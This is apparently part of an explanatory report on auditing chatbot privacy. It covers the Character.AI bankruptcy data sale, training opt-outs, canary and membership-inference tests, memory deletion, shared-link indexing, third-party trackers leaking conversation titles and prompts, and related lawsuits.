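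A group of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale as then proposed, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, adds that the sale included IP addresses, location data and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Records the company made to protect people would thus have been sold. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's press release (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*), the buyer would not have had to honor requests to delete data.

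The court added two safeguards in November. It appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale, and *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) presents the appointment as a success for Oregon's attorney general. The judge also made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Brinsa notes that nobody told the court who invests in the fund involved.

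Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says it isn't selling data to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and users will keep access to their chats. It also says that accounts of users under 18, and any data associated with them, will not transfer. This is an improvement on the November plan. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31.

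The exclusion of minors works only if the ages on the accounts are correct. The states argue that children used the service without adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, so many of their chats are probably in accounts registered to adults. If 5% of the roughly 19 million other US accounts belonged to children, the buyer would receive about 950,000 children's chat histories without breaking the terms. An auditor could estimate the real share before the transfer by checking a sample of adult accounts for mentions of school or age, though that would mean reading some very private material. The exclusion also does not settle who will look after the 2.1 million accounts that stay with the bankrupt company, or who will delete them. Some may have to be kept as evidence in lawsuits.

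It is disputed whether the old privacy policy binds the new owner. A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that it does unless users agree to changes, perhaps in return for an incentive. But the November contract calls for a court order that imposes no obligations on the buyer beyond those it has accepted. Smirks and Pangs says through Character.AI that it will maintain high privacy standards, but that promise counts only if the judge writes it into the order.

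Users don't have to wait for the ruling. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) points out that they can request a copy of their data and delete their accounts before the sale. Outside testers can use the same controls to check the handover. They would put marked chats in several adult accounts, delete some of the accounts at different times before the closing date, and send the new owner access requests in January. If deletion takes 30 days, anything a user deletes after December 1 could still be in the database when it changes hands, so the accounts deleted last are the most likely to turn up.

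## Testing users' privacy settings

Users who want to keep their chats can still limit what the operator does with them. The main settings cover model training, temporary chats, memory and shared links. The label on a setting is usually a few words, and the exceptions are on a help page. An auditor notes what a user would expect from the label, compares that with the policy, and designs a test that would expose any difference.

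### What the policies promise

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues compared six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers collected 28 documents, including each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, the policies linked from it and the guidance a new user would come across. They coded the provisions by hand, mostly using principles from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

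The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, though business customers' chats are typically exempt. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, and their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". They also found that four companies appear to train on children's chats. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, they inferred this from the lack of a stated exception for teenagers. ChatGPT's default for linked teen accounts now confirms it for OpenAI.

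The study's text reports no clear way to opt out of Google's training, but its table lists one. Google's current setting may explain this discrepancy. The switch that stops training on future Gemini chats also keeps them out of the user's saved history, so users who want a history have to accept training.

Policies also change often. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examines 74 privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries and identifies more than 3,000 sentence-level edits, caused mainly by product releases and regulators' actions. Saving dated copies is therefore especially important around a launch.

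In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) searched the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek in December 2025. They found that all four use personal data and that DeepSeek offers no opt-out. Their table includes Google's opt-out but leaves out OpenAI's, so a blank in such a table doesn't prove that a setting is missing. They also asked the chatbots whether they train on personal data, but warned that chatbots can't give verified information about their own systems.

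### The training opt-out

In ChatGPT, the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". When a user turns it off, OpenAI promises only to stop training on new conversations, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, though the user would probably expect it to stop training on all of their chats. The table compares this setting with the equivalents for Claude (Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*) and Gemini (Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*).

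| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats from before the opt-out | Not covered by the promise | Left out of future training, but not of training runs in progress | Not covered by the promise |
| Chats the user gives feedback on | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation and keeps it for up to 5 years | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats and keeps reviewed ones for up to 3 years |
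| Other exceptions | Codex, the coding agent, has a separate setting for extra context from code environments | Chats flagged for safety review can train models for the safety team | Google can still use chats to create anonymized data that improves its services |

The feedback exception is probably the most surprising to users. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer about a medical test may hand over the whole conversation for training. On Gemini, a complaint about a recipe in the evening could include that morning's chat about a divorce.

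The best evidence of whether an opt-out works comes from tracing records from users' settings, through the program that selects chats for training, to the training set. Suppose an auditor draws 5,000 conversations from a training set and finds 40 whose users had already opted out when they wrote them. If 25 of these were included because users rated them and nine because the operator flagged them for safety, six remain unexplained. At the same rate, a training set of 10 million conversations would contain about 12,000 that shouldn't be there.

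Training files often contain no account numbers, so the auditor may have to test the program that selects chats for training. The auditor creates one chat before opting out, a second after opting out, and a third that receives a thumbs-up after the opt-out, then checks which chats the program selects. It should always exclude the second. The auditor can also add a message to the first chat after opting out, because OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear how it treats new messages in old conversations. The auditor should also run the test within minutes of changing the setting, because the program might use a copy of users' settings from the night before.

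### Planting marker text

Testers without access to the pipeline can put unique text, called a canary, in a chat and later check whether a new model recognizes it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries for authors who want to know whether an AI company has trained a model on their documents. The author hides a few sequences in a document before publishing it, then asks the model questions that it should answer differently if it was trained on the sequences.

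Choosing a canary at random makes it convincing evidence that a model was trained on a chat. Suppose a tester invents 1,000 similar sentences about imaginary villages, picks one at random and puts it in a chat. If a later model had never trained on that sentence, it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than the other 999. The model's operator can measure these probabilities directly. A tester using the ordinary website usually has to ask the chatbot to complete the sentence, which is a much cruder measure.

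The tester should ask from a fresh account with web search turned off. On the original account, the chatbot could name the village from its memory of earlier chats, even if the operator never trained on them.

A model's failure to reproduce the canary proves little, because the operator may have trained on users' chats without the model learning that sentence. The operator may have used only a small sample of the chats or filtered out text that looked like nonsense. King and colleagues report that Microsoft removes names, phone numbers and email addresses before training, so it would also remove a canary disguised as an email address. They also report that Anthropic trains its models not to repeat personal data from their training sets, so a model might have learned the canary but not repeat it.

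The tester therefore needs control accounts that allow training. If the tester detects canaries from the control accounts in the model but none from the accounts that opted out, that is good evidence that the setting works. If the tester detects none from either group, the test was too weak to detect training.

Testers can also mark a whole set of texts with a faint statistical pattern, or watermark. The method in *Leave No TRACE* (2025) raised no false alarms in 12 checks on models that hadn't trained on the marked data. But the researchers used entire marked datasets to fine-tune their models (train them further on a smaller set of data), whereas a few test accounts would supply only a tiny share of a commercial chatbot's training data.

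### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model trained on a particular text, and it needs no marker. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined the task as querying a model to decide whether a record was in its training set. The test works because models tend to be more confident about text they have trained on.

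*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a test for fine-tuned models that identified 14.0% of the texts used in training, compared with 1.8% for earlier work, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of texts that weren't used. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator trained on a chat, a negative result lowers that only to about 46%, because the test misses 86% of the texts used.

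Testing more chats helps, but only to detect large violations. If the operator ignored the opt-out completely and the 14% rate applied, 20 independent tests would all come back negative only about 5% of the time. If the operator mistakenly used just 1 in 100 opted-out chats, the auditor would need to test more than 2,000 to have the same 95% chance of detecting it. The number needed is probably higher, because commercial chatbots train on far more data than most fine-tuned models. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes that the signal is hard to isolate because of the scale of the data and the similarity between texts inside and outside the training set.

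A positive result is also open to challenge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an outsider can't establish the test's false positive rate. Measuring it would require a version of the same model trained without the text, and retraining a large model isn't practical. They consider randomly chosen canaries, watermarks and the extraction of training text from the model to be sounder evidence.

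Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests they examined often misidentify a text as training data when it only closely resembles a training text. They describe an auditor who presents such a test in court, and a company that discredits it by showing how badly it performs on similar records. Thousands of teenagers write to chatbots about exam stress in nearly the same words, so a test may indicate that a model trained on one girl's message when it trained on someone else's.

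An auditor inside the company could measure the error rate on chats that the operator definitely left out of training. But confirming that a chat was left out requires the training records, and an auditor who has those can usually just look up the chat being tested.

### Temporary chats

Chatbot companies may keep a temporary chat after the user closes it. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the chat stays out of the user's history and isn't used for training, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours. Claude's version is called an incognito chat, which Anthropic keeps for 30 days, or longer if a business customer has chosen a longer period, according to *Use incognito chats*.

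Each company's policies may allow it to keep some chats beyond these limits. Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years and states no exception for incognito chats. Google says human reviewers may help check temporary chats for safety, but it doesn't make clear whether its three-year retention period for reviewed chats then replaces the 72-hour one. Account owners on Claude's business plans can also export employees' incognito chats, which employees might not expect from the name.

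A temporary chat can also use information the chatbot has already stored about the user. ChatGPT users choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before they start, and the personalized version can use existing memories. A Claude incognito chat doesn't use memory but can still draw on the user's personal preferences. Saving a temporary ChatGPT chat turns it into an ordinary one, which OpenAI may train on if the account allows training.

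To test whether temporary and ordinary chats are kept separate, the auditor tells the chatbot in an ordinary chat that the user plays the bassoon, then opens an unpersonalized temporary chat and asks for birthday present ideas. If the chatbot recommends bassoon reeds, that would suggest a leak. For the reverse test, the auditor mentions a different hobby in the temporary chat and asks for present ideas in an ordinary chat the next day. The test facts should be harmless, because OpenAI reserves the right to use limited context from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory and personalization off. If the test involved a suicide plan, the auditor couldn't tell a fault from this exception.

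Retention needs a separate test, such as an access request after the 72 hours or 30 days have passed. Neither test shows whether other companies' tracking code receives data during a temporary chat.

### What a chatbot remembers

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a detected request from the user.

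That share may be somewhat too high. The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". Their examples are all in English, although most of the users lived outside the US, in countries such as Germany, Italy, France and Spain. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a broader search that covers requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allows for typing errors.

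OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the memory entries, or about 140, contained the kinds of data that European law protects most strictly. Health data was the most common kind, and 35% of the users had some in memory. Users had requested only 84 entries in total, so even if all of those were sensitive, ChatGPT stored more than 50 sensitive entries without being asked. The exact number is uncertain because an AI model classified the entries, and it agreed with human labels only 74% of the time on average.

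The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of the entries. Their definition includes preferences and plans, so this may be less alarming than it sounds. A note that someone wants to learn Spanish could count, as could one that someone fears failure.

ChatGPT's memory has since become harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary, but it may be incomplete. Removing a fact can take several steps, and each control leaves some data in place.

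| What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes a saved memory | Mentions in past chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the chat | A separate saved memory made from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Saved memories and the original chats |
| Turns off memory | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may create new memories if the user turns it on again |

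*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes two cases from August 2026 in which a chatbot repeated a fact the user had tried to erase. ChatGPT brought up a fact right after the user asked it to forget it. Microsoft's Copilot did the same after the user deleted the fact from its saved memories, because the fact was still in the chat. One case per chatbot doesn't show how often this happens. ChatGPT's behavior is consistent with OpenAI's help page, but a user who reads only the chatbot's reply could easily believe the fact is gone.

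Deleting the message that contains the fact isn't always enough either. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user deletes the messages that mention living in Paris, but later replies still give the city away. Ohrimenko therefore defines everything that depends on a message m as

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that the model wrote with m in its context

A reply depends on a message m if m was in the context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. Any later reply that used the first reply also depends on m. Under this strict definition, deleting one early message and everything that depends on it could erase most of a long chat. Ohrimenko's proposed system, DeLLM, limits this loss by giving the model only the most relevant messages and recording which ones it used for each reply. An auditor could also use this record to look up where a fact had spread.

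To test an ordinary chatbot, the auditor tells it in one chat that the user is vegetarian and confirms in new chats that this affects its dinner suggestions. The auditor then deletes the saved memory and the original chat, waits, and asks for a dinner idea in ten new chats. The auditor deletes each of these chats before starting the next so that the answers don't create new memories.

Some meatless suggestions will come up by chance, so the auditor also needs accounts that never mentioned being vegetarian. If those accounts get a meatless suggestion 40% of the time, the test account would get eight or more out of ten by chance only about 1% of the time. The auditor should repeat the test after a day and after 31 days, because OpenAI says updates take time and allows up to 30 days for deleting information derived from past chats. Google warns that deleting an email from a connected account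 may not affect Gemini's replies until days later.

The same test works for a memory that the user has switched off but not deleted. The auditor turns memory off, checks that the suggestions return to normal, then turns memory back on and checks whether the chatbot suggests vegetarian dinners again. ChatGPT may do so, as OpenAI discloses, but a user who thought that turning memory off erased it would be surprised.

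Replies alone can't show that the operator has erased a memory, because the software may still store it without using it. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) therefore recommends checking both the replies and the stored memory, but an outside tester can check only the replies.

### Shared chats in search results

Users can share a chat by creating a link, and most would expect only people with the link to read it. King and colleagues report that OpenAI made shared chats available for search engines to index, then removed the feature after a public backlash. They found that Amazon did the same with chats from its Nova chatbot, although it removed the user's name. Removing the name gives limited protection, because details in the chat such as an employer, a street and an illness could together identify the user.

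To test sharing, the auditor creates a chat with a unique phrase, shares it and opens the link in a browser that isn't signed in. The auditor then checks the page's code for an instruction telling search engines not to list it. A search engine may never find a page that nothing links to, so the auditor should post the link on a public website, next to a link to an ordinary page that serves as a control. The auditor then searches for the phrase every few days for several weeks. If the control appears in search results and the shared chat doesn't, the protection probably works.

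The auditor should also add a message to the original chat, check whether people with the link can read it, and then delete the link. The page should stop opening, but the operator can't delete copies that readers or search engines have already made. The operator should tell users this on the sharing screen before they create a link. Gemini also lets users publish small apps made with its Canvas feature, which is a riskier form of sharing. Google warns that an app's creator can see the data people enter, and that anyone with the public link can view and edit data saved with the app.

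### Do users find and understand the settings?

An opt-out setting can work as intended and still protect few people if most users don't know about it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out of training, and 76.5% weren't sure. More than half didn't know that companies could train on their chats. Awareness may have grown since, particularly after Anthropic asked its users in 2025 to choose whether to allow training on their chats.

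Smaller studies suggest that people rarely look for these settings. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a simulated chatbot. None of them opened the training or memory controls, which were in the profile menu, as in ChatGPT. When the researchers added a privacy panel that pointed to these controls, eight people explored them and five used at least one. The panel also drew attention to privacy in general, so the controls' location may not fully explain the difference. An operator could easily try a similar panel.

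Even people who discuss sensitive subjects with chatbots seldom change the privacy settings. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who sought reproductive-health information, only three participants had actively used their chatbot's privacy and security settings. Some users may think they are already protected. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental-health support and found that participants mistakenly believed the privacy rules for licensed therapists covered these conversations.

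An operator's records can show how many users have changed each privacy setting, but not why the others haven't. If 95% of users leave training on, they may be happy to help, or they may never have seen the switch. To find out, an auditor can ask a few dozen ordinary users to turn training off and time how long each takes. The auditor then asks them whether the operator may still train on last month's chats, or on a chat they rate tomorrow. If most users find the switch but answer these questions wrongly, the operator needs to rewrite the label.

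## Measuring what chatbots send to other companies

A privacy setting limits what the operator does with a chat, but other companies may receive parts of it. Many chatbot websites contain code from analytics, advertising or customer-support companies. This code runs in the user's browser and sends data directly to those companies. Testers can record that traffic on their own computers, so they can prove more about it than about whether the operator deletes chats or trains models on them.

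### How a conversation leaves the page

A third-party tracker is usually a short program that an operator adds to its site to count visitors or learn which advertisement brought them. When someone opens a page, the tracker typically sends the company that runs it the page's address and title, along with a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. If the site is a shoe shop's, the company learns that the visitor is interested in shoes.

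Chatbots usually treat each conversation as a separate page, with a title that software writes from the user's prompt. If a teenager asks where to buy a pregnancy test, the title may mention pregnancy, and a tracker on the page reports it like any other title. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) found in *Penny for Your Prompts* that trackers collect conversation titles by the same methods they use on ordinary websites, so an operator can leak titles without intending to.

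The page's address can also expose a conversation. You.com put the user's whole prompt in the address, so any tracker that read the address received the prompt. Most chatbots put only an identifier there, which reveals nothing about the content unless the page opens without a login. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, found that several services let conversations open without a login, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole conversation. The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, objects that an earlier report from the same institute overstated this danger. By ndurner's reading, only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity leaked addresses that could give access to a conversation, and the institute had no evidence that a tracker had read one. Testers can check captured addresses, like shared links, by opening them without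 signing in.

Session-replay tools collect much more than titles and addresses. They copy the contents of the page as it changes, along with clicks and scrolling, so that designers can replay the visit and see where people get stuck. On a chatbot's page, the contents include the prompt, the reply and often the user's name. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Microsoft's replay tool, Clarity, collected the prompt from the box where the user typed it, before the conversation had a title. Operators can set such tools to mask text, but they have to remember that the text on a chatbot's page is private.

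Embedded maps and help buttons can also leak data. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracking Conversations* that Genspark sent Google the user's exact prompt when requesting a map. Claude and Mistral loaded a help button from Intercom, which received the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page opened.

### Capturing and searching the traffic

The tester opens a new account in a browser with no old cookies, then types a prompt that is easy to search for. Jazlan and colleagues used "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health question with a hint about location. The tester also writes down the title the chatbot generates, because a tracker may receive the title without the prompt.

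During the conversation, the tester records every request the browser sends, including its address, cookies and contents. The tester then decompresses the data and searches it for the prompt, the conversation's title and identifier, and the account's name and email address. A plain-text search would miss encoded copies of these details. For example, "pregnancy test" can appear as "pregnancy%20test" in a web address or as "cHJlZ25hbmN5IHRlc3Q=" in Base64, a common way of encoding data.

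Chatbots often send a user's email address as a hash, a fixed string calculated from the address. A hash can't simply be reversed, but a company that already has the address can calculate the same hash and recognize the user. The tester finds hashed addresses the same way, by calculating the common hashes of the test account's address and searching for them.

Next, the tester identifies who owns each domain that received a marker. Google owns doubleclick.net, Microsoft owns clarity.ms, and OpenAI owns oaistatic.com, though that last one looks like an outside company's domain. The tester also has to decide which outside companies count as trackers, since a company that only processes payments has a different role from one that sells advertising.

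Finally, the tester compares the recipients with the privacy policy in force on the day of the test. Jazlan and colleagues found that eight of 20 policies described only categories of recipients or purposes, without naming the companies observed receiving data. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, which had received conversation text. Naming only some recipients is arguably worse than naming none, because a reader could assume the list is complete.

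Tests should continue past the first reply because some chatbots leak data only later. Bekos and colleagues tested nine general chatbots that had already leaked titles or prompts, using a modified browser that logs what each script reads and sends. In separate sessions, they submitted a prompt, opened an earlier chat, deleted a chat, scrolled or clicked a button. Six chatbots leaked as soon as the user submitted a prompt, but QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn leaked only when the user returned to an earlier chat. Writesonic also sent the title to Google Analytics when the user deleted the conversation.

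### Twenty popular chatbots and their private modes

In a study published in April 2026, Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party. The third parties include outside analytics providers that receive none of the conversation. Advertising companies were present on 12 of the chatbots, and SeaArt contacted 13 advertising companies in one session.

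Fifteen services sent a conversation's address or identifier to outside companies. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, also sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, including the prompt about pregnancy tests and parts of the reply. Clarity received the user's name and email address as well, because the page displayed them.

Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties. Gemini's pages send their titles to Google Analytics, which isn't counted as a third party here because Google owns both. This probably won't reassure users who worry about Google's advertising business.

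Seven of the 20 services offered a private or temporary mode. In those sessions, the researchers found no conversation content or identifying information going to any third party. Only Google, the monitoring company Datadog and the map company Mapbox received requests.

This is good news for users of private modes, but it rests on one session per service. The researchers started recording only when the private chat began, so they would have missed anything the trackers collected while the ordinary page was loading. The notices in private modes also cover retention, training and personalization but not tracking, so an operator could later add trackers to its private mode without contradicting its notice.

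### Titles, prompts and email addresses

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 services between May 6 and May 20, 2026. Of these, 25 were general chatbots and 17 were services for health, law or education. At each general chatbot that allowed email registration, they used one Gmail account and one account with an address on their own mail server. Their paper appeared in October, ahead of a 2027 conference.

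| What reached trackers | General chatbots (25) | Specialized services (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation title | 13 | 8 |
| Exact prompt | 4 | 5 |
| Title and, from the same service, the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Title and email address, both received by one company | 8 | 7 |

In total, 21 services leaked titles, and nine of those also leaked exact prompts. These totals appear to include iAsk twice, once as an education service and once as a mental-health companion, so the correct totals may be 20 and eight.

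The email address links an otherwise anonymous record to a named person. Writesonic and You.com sent the address and the conversation to the same company in a single request, so the recipient almost certainly could connect them. Four other general chatbots sent them separately but with a shared identifier, such as a cookie. For Kimi and PolyBuzz, the researchers found no shared identifier, so the recipient would have needed another way to match them, such as the user's IP address. None of this shows that a company actually connected them.

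The results for specialized services are mixed, so a user can't assume that a small therapy app leaks more or less than a famous general chatbot. AI Lawyer sent the conversation's title and the user's email address together to both Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In the health category, a tracker received a prompt that began "I've been feeling really anxious". But that category did best overall, and iAsk's companion mode was its only service on the list of those that leaked titles or prompts.

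### Why the two sets of rates differ

Tracking did not fall between April and May, although the first study's figure was 17 out of 20 (85%) and the second's was 21 out of 42 (50%).

| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 general chatbots | 25 general chatbots, 17 specialized services |
| Conversation | One prompt and its reply | Two prompts, then movement between the two chats |
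| Broadest count | Any information sent to a third party: 17 | Conversation title sent to a tracker: 21 |
| Conversation text | Sent through session replay: 3 | Exact prompt sent to a tracker: 9 |
| Conversation address or identifier | 15 | Not counted separately |

Of the 20 general chatbots in the first study, 19 are also in the second. The second study added Writesonic, You.com and ZenoChat, which are three of the four general chatbots that leaked exact prompts. Neither sample is random, so neither rate is an estimate for all chatbots. The rates are even less reliable as estimates for all conversations, because each service counts once, even though a leak at ChatGPT would affect far more people than one at ZenoChat.

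The studies' findings also differ for individual services. Jazlan and colleagues saw Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sending prompts to Clarity. A few weeks later, Bekos and colleagues reported only titles for Genspark and ChatOn, and neither titles nor prompts for SeaArt. The three services may have changed their settings in between, or the search methods may explain the difference. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the traffic before searching it, while Bekos and colleagues describe looking for prompts and titles in plain and URL-encoded form. If the search method is the reason, nine is an undercount. Bekos and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check by running Jazlan and colleagues' search on it.

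Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request and tested from one location in the eastern United States. Their results don't show what happens when a user refuses cookies or is in Europe, where the rules are stricter. Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers start only after the user accepts optional cookies. Zahn writes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, a news summary of their work, that refusing these cookies only partly helps.

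### Apps, servers and contracts

A test of the website doesn't cover the mobile app, which may contain different trackers. Oliveira and colleagues tested the websites of nine services and the Android apps of the eight that had one. Six of the websites and three of the apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties. A tester has to repeat the procedure on a phone set up to reveal the app's traffic, and again on an iPhone if the promise covers iPhones.

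Operators can also send data to advertising companies from their own servers, which no test on a user's computer would detect. Some services already route analytics through their own domains. Microsoft's Copilot sends Clarity data to copilot.microsoft.com. On ChatGPT, Jazlan and colleagues saw requests to chatgpt.com with data fields related to Datadog and Statsig, two outside analytics tools, but could not see whether OpenAI passed the data on. A test that finds no browser traffic to other companies therefore doesn't establish that those companies received no data.

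An auditor with inside access can close much of this gap. The auditor can send a marked prompt and search the operator's outgoing server traffic for it, just as an outside tester searches the browser's traffic. The auditor can also check the operator's Clarity account for a replay of the test conversation. If the replay shows gray blocks instead of words, the masking works. The history of the tracker settings would show when someone turned masking on, and therefore how long earlier conversations were exposed.

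Contracts set out what the recipient may do with the data. Suppose Google receives a conversation's title through an analytics tool. The contract and the account settings should show whether Google may use the title for advertising, how long it may keep it, and whether the operator can have it deleted. Only Google's own records could show what Google has done with the title.

Test results can also go out of date quickly, because an operator can add a tracker in minutes. ChatGPT and Copilot now carry advertising, which gives their operators a reason to measure which ads work. An auditor should repeat the test after each major change to the site. A cheap automated test every week is probably more useful than a thorough one every two years.

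### Corrections and lawsuits

ChatGPT and Grok had trackers that collected conversation titles when Bekos and colleagues first tested them, but both removed the trackers during the study. TheLawGPT corrected its settings after the researchers contacted it. If nothing else has changed, the other 18 of the 21 services still leak. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace forwarded the researchers' report to the responsible staff, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged it, but the paper records no fix at any of the six.

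OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over ChatGPT's trackers. In Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a federal court in California on May 13, ChatGPT user Amargo Couture alleges that OpenAI disclosed the topics of users' questions to Meta and Google in real time. According to Couture, the topic became the title of the browser tab, and Meta's tracker sent it to Meta with cookies containing the user's Facebook ID. Couture also alleges that Google received topics, account cookies and a hashed email address. Couture seeks to represent people across the United States and is suing under federal and California wiretapping laws, among others. The California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation.

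Bekos and colleagues' measurements support part of this account. The researchers found that ChatGPT sent conversation titles to Meta and users' email addresses to Google, but they don't list Google as a recipient of the conversations. Couture's lawyers also write that Google can "decrypt" hashed email addresses. Hashes can't be decrypted, but Google could still match a hash to an address it already has.

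OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture agreed to terms and a privacy policy under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties" (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). The motion appears undecided. If the court accepts the argument, one broad sentence in a policy could cover almost any tracker, and comparing traffic with policies would rarely reveal a breach. Batt (2026), in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*, argues that California's wiretapping law requires informed agreement, and that clicking "I agree" on a generic policy may not be enough. Batt works for Tech Justice Law, a group that brings cases against technology companies.

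David Noel went further in an earlier suit against Perplexity, Meta and Google, alleging that Perplexity shared complete transcripts of conversations with the other two companies, even in its "Incognito" mode. Perplexity told RWC Pulse that it had not been served with such a lawsuit and couldn't verify its claims. Noel withdrew the case on May 1, 2026, before any of the three companies had answered the allegations, but he can file it again (PPC Land, *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain*, 2026).

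Neither measurement study confirms Noel's central claim. Jazlan and colleagues found no content going from Perplexity's private mode to third parties, and Bekos and colleagues don't list Perplexity among the services that leaked titles or prompts. But ndurner writes that Perplexity appears to have removed a Meta tracker in April 2026, shortly after Noel sued, so the studies may have tested a different version of the site than Noel used. Unrecorded traffic can't be captured later, so the best remaining evidence would be in the records of Perplexity, Meta and Google.

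## Reviewing conversations without exposing users

Testers can measure what a chatbot sends to other companies using only their own chats, but an auditor has to read users' conversations to find out how many people in danger an operator misses. In the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a month, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations contains about three harmful ones, so the auditor reads nearly 10,000 harmless private conversations to find them.

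The operator's own reviewers may read far more conversations than an auditor would. If they open every conversation the software flags, they read about 743,000 a year, and a yearly audit sample of 10,000 adds little more than 1% to that total. But nobody had a reason to read the conversations in the auditor's sample, and the audit adds another organization that could leak them.

### The dispute over monitoring

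After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was disappointed not to see "substantial new safety protocols" from OpenAI, and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened regulation (Geist, 2026). *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*, an opinion piece, compares chatbot operators to therapists, who can have a duty to warn others about a dangerous patient. The comparison has some force because the operator may be the only one who knows about the danger. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers were judging a stranger's text.

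The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, wants chatbot companies to carry more responsibility. It supports a New Jersey bill on their liability, arguing that many of them "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits" (EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?*). Liability for harm would probably lead companies to watch conversations more closely, whether or not the bill's supporters want that.

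Geist opposes making companies liable for failing to report private conversations, since this would encourage more corporate surveillance. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he points out that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike Google, writes half of the exchange and can encourage a dangerous plan. That is a good reason to check the chatbot's replies, but a weaker reason to report the user. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, is more concerned about government surveillance, which it argues such proposals would extend to private AI conversations.

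Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, notes that people confide in chatbots that feel private but have nothing like a duty of professional secrecy. Wrongful police referrals are hard to count because, Christakis writes, the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI has since published a quarterly total of referrals, but no error rate.

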